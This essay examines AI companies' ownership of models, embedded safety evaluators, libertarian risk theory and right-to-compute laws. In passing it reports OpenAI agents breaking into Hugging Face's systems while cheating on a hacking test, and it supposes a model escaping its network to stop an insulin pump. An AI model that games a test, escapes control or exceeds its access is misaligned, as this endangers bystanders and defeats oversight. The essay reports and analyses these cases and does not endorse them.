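The distinction handles the burglar well, but I am less convinced that Patricia's ownership increases the risk from her boulder. If nobody ever inspects the boulder on public land either, the walkers beneath the two boulders are in equal danger. Jaworski is more cautious in an earlier talk, *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free*, conceding that, strictly speaking, ownership increases uncertainty, and that whether this counts as an increase in risk depends on one's theory of risk. Jaworski suggests that the uncertainty might be enough to create the duty.

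A simpler explanation of why Patricia is more responsible for her own boulder is that only she may deal with it. That would give her a duty to inspect it even if her ownership had left the danger unchanged. Someone who prefers this explanation can still accept most of what Faraci and Jaworski say about owners' duties, since both explanations rest on the owner keeping others out.

### A laboratory that keeps outsiders away

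Faraci and Jaworski do not discuss AI, so what follows is an extension of their argument. An AI company is like John at the lake in that it makes the thing that may be dangerous, so it has a duty to take care even if ownership adds nothing. But it is also like Patricia, because outsiders may not come in to examine the model or read its training records. Locked doors and secured networks make the company's barrier physical as well as moral.

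The harms that people fear are largely external. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how, in July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had not interfered with OpenAI's property and, like the person walking past the house with the bomb, could not have gone in beforehand to check.

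Faraci and Jaworski allow that an immediate and serious enough danger may outweigh the duty to keep off someone's property, so an outsider who saw a real emergency might be able to ignore the company's property rights. But they add that property rights also affect whether other people can find out about a danger. This matters especially for AI models because, unlike the boulder that the walkers can see on the cliff, a model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances may look harmless from outside.

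Secrecy can also protect the public, because thieves who copied the weights of a powerful model could run it without any safeguards. Such a theft raises a problem for the distinction between internal and external harms. Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital. The harm depends on a violation of the company's property rights, so Faraci and Jaworski's definition seems to make it internal, and the company would not be responsible. That conclusion is plausible when a burglar blows himself up, but much less so when the victims are patients who had no part in the theft. If the company guarded its weights carelessly, it would surely bear some responsibility towards them.

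So the company should keep most people out, but it also has to make sure that somebody inspects the model properly. It could meet this duty, as Faraci and Jaworski state it, by inspecting the model itself. The case for outside inspectors also assumes that the company may overlook its own mistakes or have reasons to play them down, which is easy to believe given the money at stake in AI. The company could let outside inspectors in and still keep thieves out.

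In September 2026 Anthropic committed to an arrangement of this kind, with "embedded" evaluators who would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a rationale that closely fits the argument about barriers. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

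Anthropic has partly kept its promise. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they conceal.

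Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses.

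OpenAI has moved more slowly and opened up less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

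These are serious investigations, but an OpenAI employee can do much that the evaluators cannot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo's team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before the conversation can proceed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the radio reporters that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems a fair reading of "employee-like". OpenAI responds that no standards for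 embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to further employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on conversation matter because employees often know where the problems are. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, and no public evidence establishes who is right.

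Faraci and Jaworski's argument makes some of the limits on access easier to defend than others. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo when sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property the company wants to protect. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The security exception can be part of making the model safe, since a leak could endanger the public the inspection is meant to protect. The intellectual property exception protects only the value of the company's secrets, and it leaves outsiders unable to check part of the danger. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

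The arrangements are also voluntary. In Hohfeld's terms, each company is using an owner's power to give particular people permission, and members of the public gain no claim-right to an inspection. If Faraci and Jaworski are right, the companies were never morally free to leave their models uninspected, and giving evaluators access is one way to meet a duty they already had. Evaluators can examine a model and report on it, but the company still has to make the model safe. METR has the right to publish its findings but not to stop a training run.

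## The libertarian view that owners may do whatever violates no one's rights

An AI company that lets inspectors in voluntarily is treating the use of its machines as its own business, and English lawyers have long described owners this way. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* trained generations of them, wrote in 1765 that property consists in the "free use, enjoyment, and disposal" of whatever a person has acquired. *Open Source Property* (Clowney, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2015), a casebook for law students, opens with this passage and with his more famous phrase about the owner's "sole and despotic dominion" over things.

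Blackstone allowed one exception to an owner's free use of property, "the laws of the land". The exception covers any valid law, sensible or not, so it would allow a statute against training runs on Sundays as easily as one against dangerous training runs. Blackstone insisted that Parliament pay a landowner in full if it made him give up ground for a new road, but that rule gives little protection to an owner who keeps his land and loses a use of it.

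Libertarians want a stricter test, under which a law may limit what owners do only to protect somebody's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick, the American philosopher best known for this position, held that a legitimate state may only protect rights of life, liberty, property and contract. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) remarks that he may leave his knife wherever he likes, except in your chest. Waldron's knife example covered only the stabbing, but Nozick's remark also covers everywhere else the owner might leave the knife. The owner needs no reason for keeping it in one drawer rather than another, and neighbours who would prefer a different drawer have no say.

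Defenders of this view argue that people who need others' approval for each use of their things can carry out only the projects that others happen to like. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, criticises the view but describes its appeal fairly. My ownership of a thing explains why I decide what happens to it, even when other people could do more good with it. Many libertarians say that people also own their bodies, and that this is why nobody may take a spare kidney for a patient who needs it more. An owner's right also protects a project without any weighing of harms and benefits, whereas a government that weighs them may protect an unpopular project one year and not the next. The right protects a programmer who trains a model to write rude verse about ministers as firmly as one who trains a model to find tumours.

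### As much control as everyone can have at once

The libertarian test needs an account of how far each owner's control extends before it meets someone else's. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, supplied one in 2005. They are left-libertarians, who think that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, but libertarians on the right could accept their definition of full ownership. A full owner has:

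- rights to control how people use the thing
- rights to compensation if someone uses it without permission
- rights to enforce these claims
- rights to transfer them to others
- an immunity against losing any of this without consent

Full ownership is the strongest set of these rights that leaves others the same rights over everything else. One set is stronger than another if it contains every right in the other set and at least one more.

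Vallentyne and colleagues admit that no single set of ownership rights is the strongest. If victims have wider rights to collect damages and punish wrongdoers, then wrongdoers have a weaker immunity against losing what they own. The definition therefore leaves open how much a company must pay after its model has done damage, but Vallentyne and colleagues think it settles what owners may do before anyone has trespassed on anyone.

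They were answering Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford. In *Left-Libertarianism* (2004), she had argued that the idea of full ownership settles very little, because giving one person more freedom to use things leaves other people less protected from the effects. Her example is Scarlett O'Hara's plantation, Tara, in *Gone with the Wind*. If Scarlett has an absolute right to run a meat-rendering plant there, her neighbours cannot stop her, even if the smell makes their own land worthless. We can call all of them full owners without settling who should give way.

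Fried finds the same difficulty in cases that libertarians consider easy. The philosopher G. A. Cohen wrote that a self-owner's right to use his fist ends at the tip of your nose. That rule doesn't settle what happens if the fist grazes the nose by accident in a crowded street, or if the owner of the nose threw the first punch. Most people have firm views about such cases, but Fried doubts that those views come from the concept of ownership. She thinks libertarians tend to treat harm as a fact to be discovered, when almost every use of property sets back somebody's interests and a society has to decide which setbacks to allow, and why.

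Vallentyne and colleagues reply that the rights of a hammer owner and a car owner are compatible. The hammer owner's liberty covers only the hammer, so nobody can complain merely because he used it without asking. Each swing also needs the permission of whoever owns the object it hits. His liberty would conflict with the car owner's right that nobody smash her car if it meant he was free to hit anything with the hammer.

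The reply gives definite answers to some of Fried's examples. Vallentyne and colleagues count every physical effect on an object as a use of it, even an unforeseen one, so a smoker who blows smoke in your face is using your body without permission. A person who imitates your voice in a commercial, another of Fried's examples, touches nothing you own, so on this definition he seems to be within his rights, and so does a company whose model imitates it.

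These answers depend on the decision to draw the line at physical contact. Fried can still ask what in the idea of ownership requires that decision. In a second article, *Left-libertarianism, once more*, Fried (2005) maintained that self-ownership is indeterminate.

### One training run and one bystander

Suppose Nadia, who has no connection with the company, wears an insulin pump that she owns. The company trains a model on its own chips, and during testing the model breaks out of the company's network, reaches the pump and stops it. Although the company needed nobody else's permission to use its chips, it needed Nadia's to affect her pump, so it has violated her rights. Its full ownership of the chips is no defence. The hammer argument works well against Fried here because the company never had a liberty that extended to the pump.

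The company's position before the run is harder to judge. Its engineers might think there is one chance in 10,000 that the model will stop the pump and kill Nadia. Vallentyne and colleagues distinguish a strict sense of full ownership from a looser one. In the strict sense, a man who puts out a dangerous fire and accidentally sends a chip of stone flying a hundred yards violates your rights if it flicks your hand. They expect most libertarians to reject that result. In the looser sense, full ownership may depart from the strict version when at least one of these conditions holds:

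- there is only a very small probability of affecting the other person
- any harm would be trivial
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm
- the benefits to others are enormous, such as avoiding a social catastrophe

If the engineers expect the model to stop the pump, and the run will avert no catastrophe, both senses rule out the run. If the chance of the pump stopping is only one in 10,000, the first condition presumably holds, and the looser definition no longer determines whether the company may go ahead, even though Nadia would die if the pump stopped. A company that expects its model to prevent the next pandemic could appeal to the fourth condition even if the risk to her were high.

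Many people who worry about AI fear a small or unknown chance of very grave harm, and the looser definition doesn't settle such cases. It also applies to each person separately. Suppose a run has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people together. Each of them faces the same risk as Nadia, so the first condition holds for each, though the expected number of deaths is 100. To judge such a run, a libertarian needs a theory of risk as well as a definition of ownership.

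### Nozick's two kinds of compensation

Nozick tried to provide that theory in the fourth chapter of his book. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes his admission that actions which risk crossing another person's boundary "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position". A person's boundary is the limit of what he owns, including his body. The tradition Nozick started from sets no minimum for harms that are certain, since it holds that stealing a pin violates the owner's rights as surely as stealing a house. It therefore offers little help in setting a minimum for harms that are only possible.

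One option is to forbid every act that might cross a person's boundaries without consent. Flying a plane over a town would then be wrong unless everybody below had agreed to it. Nozick rejected this because it would "ill fit a picture of a free society". The opposite option, which Sobel calls "cross and compensate", is to allow any crossing as long as the person responsible pays the other person enough to leave her no worse off, by her own standards, than if nothing had happened. On Sobel's reading, Nozick accepted this for minor crossings and risks, and then looked for reasons to restrict it.

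Nozick had at least two reasons for not permitting every boundary crossing that is compensated. The first is that a payment that only just makes up for the loss gives the person who crosses the boundary all the gains from the exchange, as if every milk seller had to announce the lowest price he would take. Sobel answers that the crosser could simply pay more. The second is that if others may do something dreadful to anyone they can afford to compensate, many people will live in fear of it, and it is unclear who should compensate those who are afraid but never harmed. This worry applies strongly to AI, since a single run could frighten millions of people without injuring any of them.

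Suppose, with invented figures, that a run exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that each of them would regard $10 as making up for the risk:

10,000,000 people × $10 = $100,000,000

Under a cross-and-compensate rule, the developer owes this sum even if nobody dies, because the payment is for the risk. Nozick's test for pollution was whether those who benefit from an activity gain enough to cover such costs, and a run that failed the test should not take place. The rule also forbids a run if people would accept no realistic sum for the risk, and most people would accept none for a one-in-ten chance of death.

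The practical difficulties are severe, since people could exaggerate their price, as Sobel notes, and nobody can check. Warren also reports an objection of principle from Randy Barnett, a libertarian lawyer, that a price makes an exchange permissible because the seller accepts it. Paying her without her agreement, on his view, compensates her for a wrong but does not make it a purchase.

Nozick's "principle of compensation" concerns a different payment. People who forbid someone's risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate him for the disadvantage this causes him. Nozick's example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive, which puts him at a serious disadvantage because nearly everyone drives. Nozick did not want the principle to cover someone who plays Russian roulette on other people or uses an especially dangerous manufacturing process, because these are not a normal part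 of almost everyone's life.

A training run on 100,000 chips resembles the manufacturing process much more than the driving. If a state stopped the run because it was too dangerous, the principle would probably not require the state to pay the company. It probably would require payment if the state banned ordinary home computing. These conclusions depend on describing the company's activity as "large-scale training" rather than "using a computer". Nozick conceded that he had not worked out the details of the principle and was "not completely comfortable" relying on it.

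Nozick needed it because he wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In Warren's reconstruction, a private protection agency becomes dominant in its area, forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable, and compensates the outsiders with its own protective services. It may also forbid methods about which it has too little information. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a state could stop a run because nobody knew how dangerous it was. That would extend the argument considerably, since Nozick was writing about people who enforce justice for themselves, and he relied partly on a right not to undergo unreliable procedures.

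Many other libertarians think he had already gone too far. Murray Rothbard, the economist who led the anarchist wing of the movement, objected that once fear of risky activities justifies force, there is virtually no limit to what a state may do. Warren agrees, and would allow force against an armed robber trying to enter a house but not against a group of known robbers who meet for pizza, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely.

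A company that starts a training run is not attacking anyone, so under Warren's distinction the state would seem to have to wait until the model, or somebody using it, attacked someone. He mentions an exception for imminent catastrophe, such as a Professor Evil whose machine can destroy reality at the press of a button, but notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about it. Even those who accept the exception might find it hard to apply to a model whose dangers would appear months after training.

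### Too strict about smoke and too lenient about danger

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1985) argues that strict property rights go wrong in two opposite directions. He considers theories descended from John Locke, which treat property as a natural right. He finds that they would restrict polluters far more than their supporters expect, even though people usually associate these theories with leaving businesses alone. They may also be too permissive about risks that never cause damage.

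Sobel illustrates the first problem with an imaginary pollutant that comes from cars, lawnmowers and toaster production, and whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. It lands on them without their permission, so it infringes their ownership of their bodies. If the strength of the right doesn't depend on the size of the harm, it should take as much social good to justify causing one itch as taking one kidney, and most of the world's industry would have to stop.

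Rothbard's positions show both problems. He wanted the courts to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air, but he opposed the use of force against people whose activities were merely risky. Taken literally, these positions would let a neighbour shut down a data centre's diesel generator over any trace of exhaust, but would let a training run with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster continue until the disaster happened. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the more ordinary view that people need others' consent to impose some risks on them but not other risks. A theory that distinguishes only contact from non-contact gives no way to separate these two kinds of risk.

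Nozick's solution lets people make up for small intrusions with little compensation, but it changes what a right is. Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, complained in 1981 that it turned a person's boundary into a level of well-being below which others may not push her. Sobel thinks Mack exaggerated, since nobody may cross one person's boundary without compensating her, even to spare five others the same treatment. But Sobel agrees that Nozick abandoned the idea that owners can simply refuse.

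Mack later proposed an alternative in "Elbow Room for Rights" (2015). He argues that rights exist so that people can live their own lives, and that a system nobody could live under without constantly violating someone's rights would defeat that purpose. He concludes that the boundaries of rights should leave everyone some elbow room. Minor spillovers of ordinary life, such as the smell of a neighbour's barbecue, then violate no one's rights and require no payment.

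This is a better answer to the itch than Nozick's, because it explains why the itch was never a serious complaint. It also protects Nadia, who needs room to live her life as much as the company needs room to run its business. It would permit the hum of a data centre but not a run likely to kill people nearby. Mack's idea helps less when there is a small chance of a large disaster. A developer can say that nobody could invent anything if every unknown risk violated someone's rights, and the public can reply that nobody can plan a life around the risks other people take. To choose between these arguments, we have to decide which activities people most need room for, and Fried had already said that such decisions come before the rights.

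### Epstein's strong conception of property

Libertarian conclusions about use can also rest on an argument about good consequences. Richard Epstein, an American law professor, has defended such an argument for decades, and in *Weak and Strong Conceptions of Property* (2006) he directs it against James Harris. On the weak conception, the law firmly protects an owner's possession and right to exclude, but gives less protection to use and sale. The strong conception protects all four equally.

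Epstein calls Harris perhaps the most distinguished defender of the weak conception, although Harris included open-ended privileges of use in ownership. Epstein's complaint is about how much weight the law gives to use when a government wants to restrict it. He argues that the weak conception leaves officials too much discretion, which leads to rules that make society worse off. On his view, a government needs as good a justification for forbidding a company to train a model as for sending strangers into the company's server hall.

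Even if an owner's right to use property is protected as strongly as the right to exclude others, it can still have limits. Firefighters may break into a burning data centre without the owner's consent, and a sufficiently dangerous use could meet an equally high standard for interference. Epstein also justifies the protection by its effect on social welfare, so if leaving developers alone made society worse off because one of them caused a disaster, his argument would support stopping that developer.

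### How far this differs from Honoré's view

Honoré and the libertarians agree that a company may not knowingly use its chips to kill the neighbours, and that owners may find new uses for their property without asking for approval. But Honoré treats the limit on harmful use as part of ownership, whereas libertarians derive it from what other people own, starting with their bodies, so on their view Nadia is protected because she owns her body and her pump.

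Nozick does build one limit into ownership itself. He holds that nobody may acquire things in a way that leaves others worse off than if those things had remained open to all, and that this condition also binds later owners. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. Nozick insists that the owner never had a right to do so, and that the limit is therefore not an emergency exception to his rights. The condition might restrict a company that had bought all the world's chips, but it concerns scarcity and has little bearing on dangerous uses.

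Libertarians hold a stronger presumption in favour of use. Honoré described the limits that legal systems place on owners, whereas libertarians also judge whether those limits are just. If a statute forbids a training run that threatens nobody's rights, they think the legislature has wronged the owner, no matter how many voters disliked the project.

The two views differ most clearly on compensation. Honoré's prohibition requires the owner to stop the harmful use, and nothing in his list lets an owner pay to continue it. If cross and compensate applied to the run that endangered ten million people, a developer who paid each of them enough for the risk could go ahead without wronging anyone, including those who had asked him not to.

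## Right-to-compute laws and their claim that ownership protects use

A libertarian can argue that a needless ban wrongs the owner of a data centre, but a judge will normally enforce the ban if the legislature had the power to pass it. Some American legislators want to give owners a defence that works in court through right-to-compute laws, which require strong justification before government may restrict the ownership or lawful use of computing resources. Montana passed the first in April 2025, with help from the Frontier Institute, a think tank in the state.

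### The advocates' case

Advocates treat a computer as an ordinary possession that people also use to think and speak. Taylor Barkley's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025) compares computers to the abacus and the slide rule, which also extended what people could do with their minds. Barkley argues that the right to compute only "affirms an existing one", much as the right to free speech covered the internet before anyone had imagined it.

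Barkley also wrote an article with Bryce Chinault for the State Policy Network, an association of think tanks. They point out that a driver who breaks the traffic laws while following Google Maps still gets a ticket, and they want states to regulate "harmful conduct rather than computational capacity as such". In their view, a state would infringe the right if it told a family that their home server was too powerful to run without approval, or made a startup wait for a licence before releasing software. They also argue that people find uses for computers that no regulator could foresee, and give the example of a Japanese bakery owner whose attempt to fix a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients.

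Barkley and Chinault object for the same reason to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have set safety requirements for AI models based on their scale and the computing power behind them. They accept that the bill's thresholds were aimed at the largest developers, but they think one threshold makes the next easier to enact.

None of this is a claim that owners may harm people. The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* describes the owner's freedom in terms close to Honoré's, saying the government should stay out "as long as you're not harming others" or abusing public infrastructure.

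The distinction between tools and conduct fits a training run less well than a hammer, which hurts nobody until someone swings it. A training run is already a use of the chips, and it may produce a model that does damage before anyone decides to hurt people. OpenAI's agents, for example, were taking a test inside the company when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In such a case, a law about harmful conduct has to cover the computing itself or apply only after the damage. Advocates could answer that a company that expects to pay for damage will take care to avoid it. That answer is reasonable if the company can afford to pay and money can repair the damage.

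### What Montana enacted

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which began as Senate Bill 212, opens with five reasons for the law. The first two are about growth and competition. The third acknowledges technology leaders' fear that some applications of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety", so the legislators knew about the danger when they wrote the rest.

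They then find that the state constitution's protections for free expression and for the rights to "acquire, possess, and protect property" already contain a further fundamental right to own and use technology such as computers.

That finding lists three property rights in its first half and mentions use only in its second. An exclusion theorist could grant a company every right to acquire, possess and protect its chips without granting it any right to run them. The legislators offer no argument for adding a right to use. Their position is close to Epstein's strong conception of property, in which the law protects use as firmly as possession. Free expression gives some support for a right to use, since people cannot publish with a computer they are not allowed to switch on, but it is a stretch to extend that argument to every calculation on 100,000 chips.

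The act also seems to do more than affirm an existing right. American courts have long allowed legislatures to regulate the use of property for almost any reasonable public purpose, and Montana's test is far stricter. Barkley himself describes the act as "an additional barrier" between regulation and a person's right to use their property.

The main clause covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes". Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Most of these terms come from the strictest test American courts apply to laws affecting fundamental rights. A narrowly tailored law restricts no more than it must to serve the government's interest, and "demonstrably" means the government must prove that its action meets these requirements.

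The clause is poorly drafted because its description of the restrictions, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", could mean either that every restriction on lawful computing infringes those rights or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. On the second reading, an owner would first have to prove a constitutional violation, and the act would add little.

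The definitions are broad. Computational resources include any tool, digital or analog, that helps anyone process, store or use information, so a paper notebook seems to qualify. A government action is any law, ordinance, rule, condition, test, permit or administrative practice that restricts the "common or intended use" of such resources by their owner or the owner's invitees. The law covers government bodies from the state down to the smallest town.

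In Hohfeld's terms, the owner gains a limited immunity against government. The act gives nobody a claim-right against private parties, so a rival may still buy up the electricity a data centre needs. It also provides no payment for lost use. Legislators placed the main clause, *2-10-204. Right to compute* (Montana Legislature, 2025), in the chapter of the state code on agency actions that affect private property.

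A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
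- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances that physical data-centre infrastructure creates

The last item is the closest the act comes to Honoré's prohibition of harmful use. It would cover a cooling system that keeps the neighbours awake, but it applies only to the building and its equipment. The list does not mention harm a model might do after leaving the building over a network.

The bill's title originally required "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Legislators struck out those words and settled for a weaker requirement, a written risk management policy, which an operator may write after putting the system to work. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says the Montana law includes a mandatory shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text contains neither. Even the original requirement concerned systems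 that run infrastructure and would not have applied to training a model.

### A permit for large training runs

Suppose Montana now passes a second law, under which nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a permit. To get one, a company must show that it can keep the model contained. The company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the limit in under a third of its ninety-day run:

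10^26 operations ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

A family with one such chip would need nearly 8,000 years, so this law would not affect home servers. The company, however, can challenge the law under the Right to Compute Act, which includes permits among the government actions it covers.

The state might reply that the act protects only lawful purposes, and that training without a permit is now unlawful. If courts accepted that reply, the act would protect nothing, because every ban would make its own target unlawful. Judges generally avoid readings that leave a statute with no effect. A more sensible approach is to ask whether the company's purpose would be lawful if the new law did not exist. Selling a useful product would be lawful, but breaking into hospital networks would not, because laws that apply to everyone already forbid it. Under this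 approach, the laws that determine which purposes are lawful are roughly what Harris called property-independent prohibitions.

This removes the circularity, but it also shows how much "lawful purposes" differs from "harmful use". Honoré's man with the fireworks has a lawful purpose, but he still may not set fire to the house next door. A company that trains a dangerous model to sell it also has a lawful purpose, so it can invoke the act however dangerous the training run is, and the state then has to pass the test.

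If the model's danger is real, preventing it is very probably a compelling interest, although the list leaves it out. The list "includes but is not limited to" its four examples, and preventing mass death is at least as important as preventing deepfakes. The legislators also mentioned the danger in their opening reasons and chose to leave the list open. This counts against an argument the company could make, that legislators who knew about the danger and named only physical nuisances must have meant to exclude it.

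The state would have more trouble showing that the permit is necessary and narrow. The number of operations measures the size of a calculation, and a large calculation may be harmless. A weather model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would need a permit, while a small model designed to help with biological weapons would not. The company could also propose a less restrictive rule, such as letting it train without a permit and testing the model before release. The state would answer that some dangers arise before release, and could cite the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have a better chance if officials had to issue the permit whenever a company took specified precautions than if they could refuse for any reason.

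The state could first point out that both laws are ordinary statutes. A legislature can generally override its own earlier work, so it could exempt the permit from the Right to Compute Act. The company would then have to persuade a court that the constitution itself contains the right. Legislators stated that opinion in the finding, but judges have the last word on what a constitution means. The act therefore restrains a city council much more securely than it restrains the legislature that passed it. It also does not affect federal law, so it would not limit a permit system enacted by Congress.

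### Who has to prove what

The act resembles Honoré's account more than its supporters' language about new frontiers of freedom might suggest. Both leave owners free to invent new uses within limits, and Honoré expects an objector to identify the limit that the owner has crossed. The act differs by requiring the government to prove that the limit is justified, whereas Honoré's account does not require anyone to defend a limit once a legal system has it.

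That burden matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a run is. Suppose the experts are evenly divided about whether the company's model would escape its control. Under the act, the run goes ahead because the state has not demonstrated that stopping it is necessary, while under the permit law it waits because the company has not shown that it is safe. The evidence is the same in both cases, and everyone involved might agree that a harmful run is wrong. Honoré's prohibition does not settle the dispute, because it forbids harmful use without specifying who must prove that a use is harmful.

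Advocates have good reasons for putting the burden on the state. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never hurt anyone, and officials who refuse a permit are seldom blamed for discoveries that the refusal prevents. Barkley warns that waiting until people fully understand future computing could mean decades of uncertainty.

With a large training run, though, the company holds most of the evidence. As Faraci and Jaworski argued about the boulder on Patricia's land, an owner who keeps others out also keeps them from checking the danger. A state that wanted proof would have to inspect the company. But the act's definition of government actions lists "test" alongside "permit", so the state might need the evidence from a safety test to justify requiring one. A sympathetic judge could treat a demand for information as a light restriction that needs less proof, though the act's wording doesn't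 provide for this.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. If the state delays a safe run, the company loses time and money, and the public gets a useful product later. If it permits a disastrous one, nobody may be able to undo the result. Presuming that people may compute freely makes sense where they can correct their errors, which covers nearly all computing. Kendall Cotton, who heads the Frontier Institute, wants the same strict test for rules that affect computers "on a small scale or a big scale", as he says in KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*. His argument is much weaker for large-scale computing.

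### Bills in other states

In August 2025, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, adopted a near-copy of Montana's act. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* leaves a blank for each state's constitutional rights. It also omits the section requiring operators of critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, although such policies still come first on its list of compelling interests.

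New Hampshire considered two measures. CACR 6 would have put the right into the state constitution, where an ordinary statute could not override it. The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026). HB 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), added privacy to the rights of property and expression. Its main clause avoids Montana's drafting flaw by forbidding any restriction that fails the test. A House committee backed it 15–0, and the House passed it in March. The Senate voted on it in May, but the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

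An Ohio House committee amended HB 392 and approved it in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. The amended text of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* binds state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature, so it would not apply to a permit law that the legislature passed. The bill also protects "lawful use" where Montana's act has "lawful purposes". This makes the circularity harder to avoid, because a run without a required permit is not a lawful use.

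Some of the criticism in Ohio came from supporters of the idea. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complained in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) that the bill's exceptions were too generous to government. It feared that the exception for AI-generated content would let officials punish a developer for what a user had made, and that hostile towns would use the nuisance exception to extract money from existing data centres. The committee's version keeps both exceptions.

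Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports other critics' warning that large corporations would benefit most from the laws, because states and towns would find it harder to regulate AI projects. It also reports that a similar measure in Idaho died in committee, and lists South Dakota among the states considering one. In 2026, South Dakota's legislature instead passed its *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, which protects residents from higher utility costs and clarifies the authority to regulate data centres that draw ten megawatts or more.

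Gizmodo reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to curb state AI rules that his administration considers too burdensome. The right-to-compute movement wants the same outcome, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order.

### The lawsuit in Missoula

Montana's act reached court in November 2026. In October, the city of Missoula had changed its zoning code to prohibit all data centres except some small ones. CubCloud AI, a local company with 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre, complies with the new rules but says they prevent it from expanding. It sued, with lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that hopes to set a precedent for other states. Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026) reports the company's claim that new facilities would produce no noise, odours or physical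 intrusions that could count as a nuisance.

The city replies that the act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please". This argument is respectable, because a zoning rule governs where a building may stand and leaves the owner free to compute elsewhere. CubCloud can respond that the act covers ordinances, and that a near-total ban in the city goes well beyond regulating location. The company's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, told MTPR that much larger data centres should face strict regulation (*Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, 2026), although the act he relies on makes no distinction by size.

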